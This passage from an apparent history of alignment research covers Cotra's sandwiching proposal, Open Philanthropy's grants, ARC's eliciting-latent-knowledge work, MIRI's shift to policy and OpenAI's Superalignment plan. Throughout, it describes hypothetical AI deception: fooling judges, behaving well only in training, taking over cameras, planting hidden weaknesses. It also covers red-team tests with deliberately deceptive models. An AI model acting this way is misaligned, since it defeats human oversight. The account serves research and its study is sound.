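A reader of the essay doubted that human feedback could measure success, since people would reward answers that looked good. The reader compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should do but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Even after centuries of practice, the reader argued, the result is usually worse than what an owner trained in law would write. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem but thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead to the conceptual progress needed to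 solve it.

Yudkowsky read a draft and was much more positive than Cotra had expected. He strongly agreed that companies would not do enough of this work. He said that if Open Philanthropy failed to fund a proposal as good as the summarisation project, he would write to other funders or perhaps have MIRI pay for it. But he thought the central problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking or how to make it think anything else, so he had more hope for methods for looking inside the model than for ways of influencing it from outside. He also warned that about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so he thought a call for proposals should state the problem precisely and leave the method open. Cotra revised the draft to make it less focused on one approach.

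Yudkowsky's sharpest criticism was of Cotra's plan for what comes after sandwiching. Cotra expected that if a method let weaker judges match stronger ones across several tasks, it would probably keep working once a model became slightly better than every human. Yudkowsky objected that the later model might understand human psychology well enough to fool its judges, might search much harder for answers that please them, or might change the world it was operating in. He wanted researchers to state which conditions their experiments depended on. Sandwiching cannot settle whether the method would keep working, because it checks the results against human experts who are better than the model, and at that point there would be none.

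Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, objected that the proposal would slow feedback. He argued that researchers could try many techniques quickly if they worked directly on getting models to report everything they know, but would spend much of their time on engineering for one task if they also had to produce something useful. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check on whether the problem was hard enough, and that researchers should skip the product engineering. By the end Hubinger was more sympathetic, though still worried about wasted effort. The exchange suggests that work on existing models does not necessarily give researchers quick feedback.

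### The 2021 request for proposals

Cotra told a reader of the essay that people concerned about long-term AI risk had so far put significantly more researcher-hours and dollars into conceptual research, experiments in toy worlds and mainstream machine learning safety than into work of this kind. On 28 October 2021, less than eight months after the essay was published, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) lists Cotra as a co-author of the part on human feedback, and Steinhardt, one of the advisers from the 2016 MIRI review, as a co-author of the part on measuring risks.

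Open Philanthropy's call for proposals offered academics, company researchers and independent applicants up to $1 million per project for up to two years. Its stated rationale assumed that advanced AI would consist of large neural networks. Developers might train these networks on human judgements, and the call described four ways this could fail. Some behaviour would be too complex or slow for people to judge. A model with bad goals might deceive its judges, or behave perfectly throughout training so that its developers would release it. A model might also keep its abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal there.

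The call set out four research directions. The last column of the table gives the number of recipients in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

| Research direction | What the funder wanted | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measurements of specific failures and of how they change as models improve | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | General ways to get good training signals for tasks that are hard or expensive to judge | 7 |
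| Interpretability | Explanations of how networks compute, preferably ones that extend to large models | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe | 8 |
| Other | | 1 |

Only the seven grants for human feedback came close to what Cotra had proposed. The call was broader than her essay, and its interpretability direction was closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for.

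The call had no separate direction for theoretical work, apparently because Open Philanthropy wanted research that would apply to the kind of AI it expected. It did not cite the speed of feedback as a reason, but its terms made progress easier to follow. Applicants had to outline their steps and explain how a good outcome would help prevent the failures above. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end. By comparison, MIRI had received general support for up to three years at a time.

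Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first listed the total as $14,459,002, almost exactly what MIRI had received in its four grants from 2016 to 2020. A later version listed $15,700,072, and Good Ventures now lists $16,604,737, after an update in May 2025. If the list of 24 recipients is complete, the average is about $700,000 per recipient. Nearly all of them worked at universities, including Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT. The money therefore went to established machine learning groups that could take on students and run experiments immediately, and theoretical research could not easily have offered as many such groups.

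The published record lists names and sums but not findings, so it is hard to say what the $16.6 million achieved. One sign that Open Philanthropy was satisfied is its further grant of $562,128 over two years for David Bau of Northeastern University, an interpretability researcher from the first round, to study large language models. In 2025 it also opened a larger call of the same kind, planning to spend roughly $40 million.

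### Christiano's quick way of doing theory

Christiano had led the project that Cotra held up as an example, but he chose to work on theory himself. He thought that work on existing models was among the best kinds of alignment research for large numbers of people, but that his own time was better spent on conceptual work. In April 2021 he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit (EA Forum, *Alignment Research Center*).

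He had described his method shortly before. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he drops the algorithm or repairs it. If he can't, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes a failure easier to find. If he still finds no such story once the algorithm is fully specified, it is ready for someone to build and test. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

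Christiano thought this could be faster than experiments, because it is often easier to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He could also work with simple, extreme cases, since a good algorithm should survive those too. And if he considered a wide range of possibilities, he did not need to know what future AI would look like.

The problem of finding out what a model knows is an example of how the rounds work. Suppose an AI watches the world through cameras, predicts what they will show after each possible action, and picks the plan whose predicted video people like best. If the AI comes to understand the world better than people do, it could find a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows a pleasing video while something quite different happens. The AI's model of the world would still contain the truth, and ARC calls the task of getting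 at that hidden information eliciting latent knowledge.

Christiano's next algorithm gives the people AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. This fails if the AI learned about the world from huge amounts of video, through a process that nobody can break into steps small enough for an assistant to check. The AI might correctly predict which program is running on a computer that no camera can see, and the assistants would have no way to reach that prediction.

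A third algorithm searches only for models of the world that predict the video and that a person can understand with help. Suppose the most accurate model describes the world atom by atom. Any model that predicts the video well must then include all the facts about atoms. Adding a translation into human terms makes the model longer, and therefore less probable, without improving its predictions, so the search leaves the translation out. Christiano then found a flaw in this scenario, which is that a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the difficulty came back when he changed the scenario so that the AI reasoned with coarser concepts that were still alien to people.

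None of these rounds required data or a training run, but they relied on Christiano's own judgement instead of evidence. He could reject an algorithm that would have worked because of a story that could never happen, or keep a bad one because he failed to imagine a real danger. Christiano admitted that the problem was extremely imprecise and that this would put off traditional theorists. He compared it to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they settled on exact definitions.

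He also had modest expectations for theory alone. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. Even if theory succeeded, he expected practical work to need orders of magnitude more investment, so he wanted both done in parallel.

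Christiano could reject an idea in an afternoon, but anyone funding the work could not necessarily judge that decision as quickly, because they would have had to follow his reasoning closely to know whether he was right.

### ARC's money and its programme in 2026

Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1,250,000. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates the first to March 2022 and the second, for two years of general support, to November 2022. Together they come to about 9% of the current total for the 2021 call. That comparison exaggerates any preference against theory, because ARC was new and very small. General support could also pay for more than theory, such as ARC's project to evaluate AI models, which later became the separate organisation METR.

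Christiano later left to work on AI safety for the US government, and his *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces his return as executive director. ARC has five full-time researchers, including him. Its research has moved from failure stories to mathematics that a computer can check against real calculations. For example, the usual way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is to sample many inputs, run the network on them and average the results. ARC tries to calculate the average from the network's internal numbers instead. It conjectures that for every type of network, some calculation of this sort does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

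According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC has an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron. ARC has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms. Entrants can quickly find out whether they have succeeded, so this part of the theory now has the fast external test that the failure stories lacked. The test is still far from the goal, because random networks are untrained and the models that matter have trillions of parameters.

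Christiano hopes eventually to explain why a model gives good answers in training. He hopes to use that explanation to predict when the model will stop giving good answers, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

He argues for doing this now so that a different approach is ready if existing methods fail. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that they will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thinks they could well break down together. For example, if models learn to behave well only to satisfy their training, every attempt to shape behaviour by adjusting the training could fail at once.

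Christiano says this even though he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The advisers who reviewed MIRI in 2016 had treated an early arrival as a reason to doubt MIRI's theory. Christiano draws a different conclusion, partly because his theory is about neural networks and partly because he thinks people will be too busy with emergencies to develop a new approach later.

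Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues research like ARC's. He expects ARC to grow rapidly within months, but he has not given its budget or named its current funders. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the idea is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

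## 2017 to 2024: MIRI moves from research to policy

While Christiano wanted a theory that would apply to neural networks, MIRI spent much of the same period looking for an alternative to them, and then turned from research to persuading governments and the public. The first thing MIRI gave up was a programme built around software experiments, and it kept supporting agent foundations for more than three years after that, so "MIRI found theory too slow" oversimplifies this history.

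### The 2017 research directions

Early in 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would probably come sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* gives several reasons, including that AlphaGo had succeeded without any new conceptual breakthrough, so other skills might need fewer breakthroughs too. The staff did not agree on a date, and as a group they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But an earlier date changed which research could be useful in time, and made it more likely that the first AGI would resemble existing machine learning. MIRI started private exploratory work and looked for software engineers who could quickly build and test ideas.

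In 2017, MIRI scaled back its 2016 agenda on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to like better than agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the work had proved less tractable than the other agendas, and the researchers on it moved to other projects.

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new directions in general terms. Staff were writing software to test their intuitions, and tools that let them repeat those tests quickly. They hoped to find a new basis for optimisation, the search for whatever best achieves a goal, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps. They also wanted to build parts of a thinking system whose reasoning people could follow, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet turned into a program.

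Although the work involved programming, the agenda was closer to theory than to experiment. The experiments were not on trained neural networks, and the goal was "deconfusion", which for Soares meant becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happened if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By 20 he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed to resolve the puzzle. He thought people were still similarly confused about optimisation and about aiming an AI at a goal. He warned that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

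The new work was easier to staff. Previously MIRI could speed up its research only by finding a rare kind of mathematician, but now it could use good engineers from many backgrounds. Soares also thought the work gave researchers a better idea of what to try next, so new staff no longer had to share their colleagues' research taste so closely. MIRI wanted quicker experiments, but it also considered the supply of researchers, as Cotra would in 2021.

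### Private research

MIRI also decided to keep most new results to itself. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why publishing might be unsafe. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so rounding errors can't mislead anyone. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventors could safely have shared it with everyone. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance which of these an insight about alignment would resemble. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

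He expected MIRI to lose outside feedback and some donations because of the policy. MIRI could afford to lose donations because it had raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times what it raised in 2016. About 42% of the 2017 total came in cryptocurrency, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy gave that year.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that several donors disagreed with its secrecy policy or said they had too little evidence to compare MIRI with other causes. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers, wrote that he thought secret research was significantly slower than public research because it lacks the same feedback loops, though some people at MIRI believed the opposite. If he is right, some of MIRI's slowness came from its secrecy and had little to do with theory.

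### The admission of December 2020

By the end of 2019 MIRI was spending around $6 million a year and had a research team of about 20. In that winter's fundraising appeal, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He was encouraged by things like noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had hoped for exciting results by then but still expected them reasonably soon, noting that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

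In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave it up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He argued that a team in that position should drop its project and try something with a real chance of success.

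The two statements show how hard it was to judge this research, even from inside MIRI. For three years the main evidence of progress was the researchers' own sense that they were less confused, and they still felt they were making progress a year before the work ended.

MIRI was giving up only on its 2017 research directions. Some staff who had worked on them left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new ideas. MIRI continued its agent foundations research, and the public work it found most interesting that year was theoretical. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as a choice about how to divide up a situation. "Infra-Bayesianism", from Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering.

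MIRI also reported that many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places during the pandemic, which gave them shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest change was the decision to move away from the 2017 directions. Faster feedback may have helped the researchers drop a failing idea sooner, but it did not lead to a better research direction.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking only for themselves compared the two programmes. They thought agent foundations had clearly been worth it at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They thought an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021, apparently the last stage of the same engineering-heavy work, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. By this account, the older theoretical programme did better than the one with faster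 feedback, though influencing discussions is a much lower bar than helping anyone align an AI.

### From 2021 to the January 2024 strategy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, debated with other alignment researchers and wrote up its view of the situation. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI still had money for research, but its leaders had no research they wanted to expand. Roko, a forum user who asked what MIRI was doing, found 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022 and assets of about $20 million.

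In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, announced three objectives that MIRI had adopted during 2023. They were to try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide audience, and to continue some research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research. In April Harlan Stewart, who was reviving the newsletter, called policy and communications MIRI's "new top priority".

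Bourgon gave several reasons. MIRI had become more doubtful that alignment research would have time to succeed unless governments gave it more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophic AI with few or no new algorithms.

The public and politicians had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought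 policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

This reversed a choice that Soares had defended in 2018, when he argued that MIRI should focus only on research because most people worried about AGI were already doing some kind of outreach.

The announcement also included an autumn 2023 poll in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take to reach AGI. The median was 9 years, and one answer of 52 pulled the mean up to 14.6.

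One staff member recorded a dissent. They supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI was better at research in the medium and long term. They wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. The research they proposed would have supported regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements properly and by drawing on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks. They expected more from persuading the people who run AI labs and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. They also thought technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, were more urgently missing than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They wanted experiments because they would be persuasive, and did not mention speed.

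### The agent foundations researchers leave

Five months after the announcement, MIRI said that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI, but as AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or letting it run itself under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

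MIRI was not short of money. At the end of the year MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years.

Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and had then applied for grants and jobs. He had no grant yet, so he opened a Patreon page, where people could pledge monthly payments. Its tiers started at $5, and readers told him to add much higher ones after somebody quickly took the $500 tier. Demski meant to continue working on tiling agents, the problem of how an AI can change itself and stay safe, which was behind Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

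A reader of MIRI's newsletter who was advising the team at first considered the decision a serious mistake, because they thought the theory might prove critical and wanted it ready for when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, the reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. Most of the researchers seemed likely to find a sponsor to handle their funds, but they had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda.

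### Two meanings of "too slow"

Theory might be slow in itself, because an idea takes longer to check by argument than by experiment. Or all alignment research might be slow compared with progress in AI. MIRI's statements mostly support the second explanation. At the end of 2024, MIRI said that research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. In his 2020 statement, Soares also measured progress against a deadline, and the project he was describing had been designed for rapid testing.

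Other funders moved money to experiments on existing models, but MIRI never did so on any scale. Soares had argued in 2018 that an AGI built on principles similar to those of current systems would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved current systems' scores. In 2024 Bourgon described most of the field as working on subjects other than the central difficulties. Both objections concern the relevance of the research, so the faster feedback that experiments offer would not answer them.

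The team's departure is the best evidence that MIRI had lost faith in theory specifically, but the stated reason was again the time left. Until then, agent foundations had not obviously been falling behind. In 2017 Soares forecast that year's public progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and MIRI later scored the results. Decision theory got a 3 and research on how an agent can model a world that contains it got a 2, both as predicted. Research on how an agent can trust a successor or helper got a 4, when Soares had predicted a 1. MIRI was scoring its own work against modest predictions, but its theorists met or beat them in the same year that its leaders turned to something else.

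The poll alone doesn't explain the decision either. Nine years is enough for six attempts of 18 months each. With the invented numbers from the worked example, six attempts would give theorists about a 71% chance of a lasting result, compared with 30% for experimenters. Someone who accepts the poll's median and still abandons theory must think that each attempt has much less than a 30% chance of success, or takes much longer than 18 months.

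Soares gave one argument in 2018 that theory is slow by nature. He suspected that researchers can clear up some confusions only after clearing up others. A funder can pay a hundred teams to run a hundred experiments at once, but extra theorists can't shorten a sequence of steps that have to happen in order.

### Does the move discourage technical work?

A reader of the January 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from doing technical research. The reader said that the people applauding the change probably had no power over governments but might have helped solve the problem.

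After the agent foundations team left, others also asked MIRI why it had stopped paying for research that would make use of a pause in AI development. They argued that a pause is valuable because people can use the time. One said MIRI should care about the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights, so a delay without new insights would be worth nothing. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The employee said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but was glad that the research existed.

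Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, then leave the problem of aligning smarter-than-human AI to them. On this view, alignment research done now would matter less, even during a long pause, though one reader noted that those smarter people would presumably still want as much earlier work as possible.

The prediction about discouragement is hard to check because people who decide against a career in alignment rarely announce it. Funding for technical work continued, as Open Philanthropy's larger call in 2025 showed. The immediate harm was to theorists like Demski, who lost an employer that paid for a kind of research few others would fund.

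### Technical governance, and MIRI's budget since

MIRI still calls part of its new work research. Its technical governance team, which began in 2024 with Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, studies how governments could limit AI development and check that others are doing the same. The team has examined weaknesses in companies' safety policies, responded to official consultations in the United States and taken part in drafting the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. It also studies how to verify what computer chips are being used for without relying on the owner's word.

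The team's largest proposal is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to current, safe applications. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship with the team, paying $1,200 a week.

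MIRI's other main project was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in 2025 but cost MIRI far more than it earned. MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others use its existing material (MIRI, 2025), but it still started a news channel that summer (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

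MIRI now spends about as much as it did at the height of its research.

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Agent foundations and the first private projects |
| 2019 | About $6 million | The 2017 directions |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The 2017 directions, until the change in December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Communications and governance |
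| 2026 (median budget) | $8 million | Communications and governance |

MIRI's 2026 budget assigns about $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research. Research includes most of the governance work, so alignment research gets only part of the $2.3 million, and MIRI describes that part as a small amount.

MIRI thought its new strategy might be easier to fund than its theory had been, because the case for it is simpler and less technical. But its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, toward a goal of $6 million by the end of 2025. When a forum user asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results, an employee answered that MIRI wanted donors who would back many unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, and that people who wanted to buy a known product should give less. In this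 way, MIRI's policy work depends on the same kind of trust from donors as its theory did.

MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The two gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

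## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment team and its grants

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale to solve most of these problems.

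### OpenAI's approach in 2022

Leike and two colleagues had set out the thinking behind this in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They called their approach iterative and empirical, meaning that they would try to align their most capable models and learn from what worked and what didn't.

Their main example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model 100 times larger, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Paying customers then told OpenAI things it had not learned from public benchmarks, including that some of them found InstructGPT noticeably less creative.

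The three researchers did not expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because it works only if people can tell good work from bad. So they also trained models to help people judge. One model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws. The last stage of their plan was to train AI systems to do alignment research. They thought it would be very hard to find a method that works for AI of any ability, and they hoped an AI system could look for one faster and better than people.

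They also said the plan's main risk was that the least capable model that could really help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

### Leike's case for experiments

Leike defended the approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that in conceptual work it is unclear whether anyone is making progress, or how much. The best available sign is whether other researchers think so, and they mostly disagree. He argued that a problem becomes much easier once researchers have a system that works, even badly, and a measure that shows whether each change improves it. For example, they can time how long it takes people to get past a model's safety measures, or plant a flaw in an answer and see whether people find it more often with an AI assistant's help.

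Leike did not apply this argument about slow feedback and the difficulty of judging quality to all theory. He thought conceptual ideas were on shaky ground only if they lacked both experiments and mathematical proofs. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said there was room for much more theory than people were doing, especially about scalable oversight and how models generalise. He complained that little existing theory dealt with the methods experimenters used, and that results often needed assumptions that don't hold in practice. He added that people who tried such theory would at least be good at judging an AI's attempts at it.

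Leike's team had also tested Christiano's theoretical worry that a model might know things it did not tell people. The team trained a model to distinguish good answers from flawed ones, then asked a similar model to criticise the flawed answers. If the first model spotted flaws that the second didn't mention, the second probably knew more than it said. The difference between the flaws spotted and the flaws mentioned was surprisingly small, and the team struggled to produce a clear example of the problem on other tasks. Leike concluded that the hardest obstacles probably lay elsewhere, though it worried him that larger models did not do better.

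The test could not cover Christiano's central case, a model that understands the world far better than its judges. Leike knew this, and wrote that researchers who win on easy mode might still lose on hard mode. He has since said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still on easy mode because models aren't really superhuman yet.

### Train, validate, stress-test

The Superalignment plan had three steps.

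The first was to train the automated researcher with scalable oversight. People are bad at finding bugs in computer code, for example, so a second model points out a possible bug and the person only has to check it. With this help, people can supervise models on harder tasks, including giving better critiques, and the process can repeat. The team also wanted to know what a model does on tasks that nobody checks.

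The second step was to check the result with methods that the researchers had not trained the model to pass, since it might only have learned to look aligned. One method was to search inside the model for signs of deception. Because a large model has too many parts for people to inspect, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Most of the explanations were poor, but a model could also score them, so researchers could see at once whether a change to the method helped.

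Finally, the team would deliberately train deceptive models and see whether the first two steps caught them. To keep this safe, they would give the models a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Leike compared it to testing an office's security by hiring someone to get in and shake your hand.

Leike told Filan that after two years the team should have the methods, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He said the automated researcher should be mostly finished after three years, leaving one year for superintelligence.

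### Is checking easier than doing?

All this depends on alignment research being much easier for people to check than to produce. Leike argued that the same is true of work in most fields. For example, it is easier to compare two smartphones than to build one, and easier to see who is winning a football match than to play well.

Leike's evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least about 1,000 hours, and reviewers together spend about 12 hours on each paper. Yet separate committees judging the same papers made the same decision 77% of the time, though two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time if each accepted about a quarter of papers. Leike also admitted that a paper good enough for NeurIPS does not necessarily advance human knowledge.

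Leike also gave counterexamples, in which checking is harder than producing. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours. The most worrying cases involve an author who wants to fool the checker. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Leike was also less hopeful about getting AI's help with philosophical questions, where it is easy to write persuasive arguments that nobody can refute. This is a serious limit, and Carlsmith would automate conceptual research last for much the same reason.

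Leike had a good reply to anyone who altogether rejects the premise that alignment research is easier to check than to do. If it weren't, a person who solved the problem could not convince anybody else, and every AI company would have to solve it again. This shows only that every approach needs the premise, not that people could check research written by an AI that might be trying to deceive them.

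### A bet on speed

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If AI did its share in almost no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 100 times faster at 99% and 1,000 times faster at 99.9%. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would start improving very quickly, from one week to the next, and that people alone could not keep up.

The premise about checking also matters because the time people spend checking limits how fast research can go. If people need a fifth as long to check a piece of work as they once needed to do it, research can go at most five times faster, no matter how many copies of the AI are running.

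Under this plan, the slowest research would come last. Leike thought that aligning a superintelligence would take much more confidence than experiments can give. He hoped for formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but did not know whether either was possible. He expected the first automated researchers to start by working out how to align their own successors, which would do the same in turn, until some later system could do research of a very different kind.

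So OpenAI was postponing theory until AI could do it quickly. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, AI cuts the time for a theoretical attempt from 18 months to 6, and Leike hoped for a much bigger cut. Christiano has similar expectations but wants people to do the theory now.

Speed was also why OpenAI promised the team computing power instead of staff. The field had more promising projects than researchers, and a company can buy chips much faster than it can train scientists. Leike described the aim as turning compute into alignment. The team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to exceed 100 within the four years.

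Outsiders doubted that the plan would work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), praised the commitment but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within its four-year deadline. Leike gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier.

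### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. In its experiments, a small model supervised a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman models. Unlike Cotra's sandwiching experiments, which needed groups of people with different skills, this setup needed no people, which the team listed as an advantage because it made feedback fast.

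The experiment had three parts. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They trained a large model on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model had closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

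If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A large model that copied the small model perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

The team hoped the student would do better than this because it had already learned how to do the task. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to make clear what the task is. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about 10 million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

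| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student for trusting its own judgement, which raised the share to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% in some cases where the models were closer in size | Training two models of intermediate size along the way |
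| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra practice on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

No method worked on all three tasks. Results were worst on predicting people's preferences, which was the most important task because OpenAI uses a model that does this to train ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

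The researchers had checked their methods against the correct answers many times while improving them, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside until late in the project to guard against misleading results. They also described two ways in which the experiment might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, whereas a superhuman model's best abilities may not appear in any text. They partly tested the second concern with image models that had never seen labelled pictures, and the student models still did better than their supervisor.

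Leaving people out of the experiment made it faster but less realistic. The team suggested checking the results by having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

### What later work found

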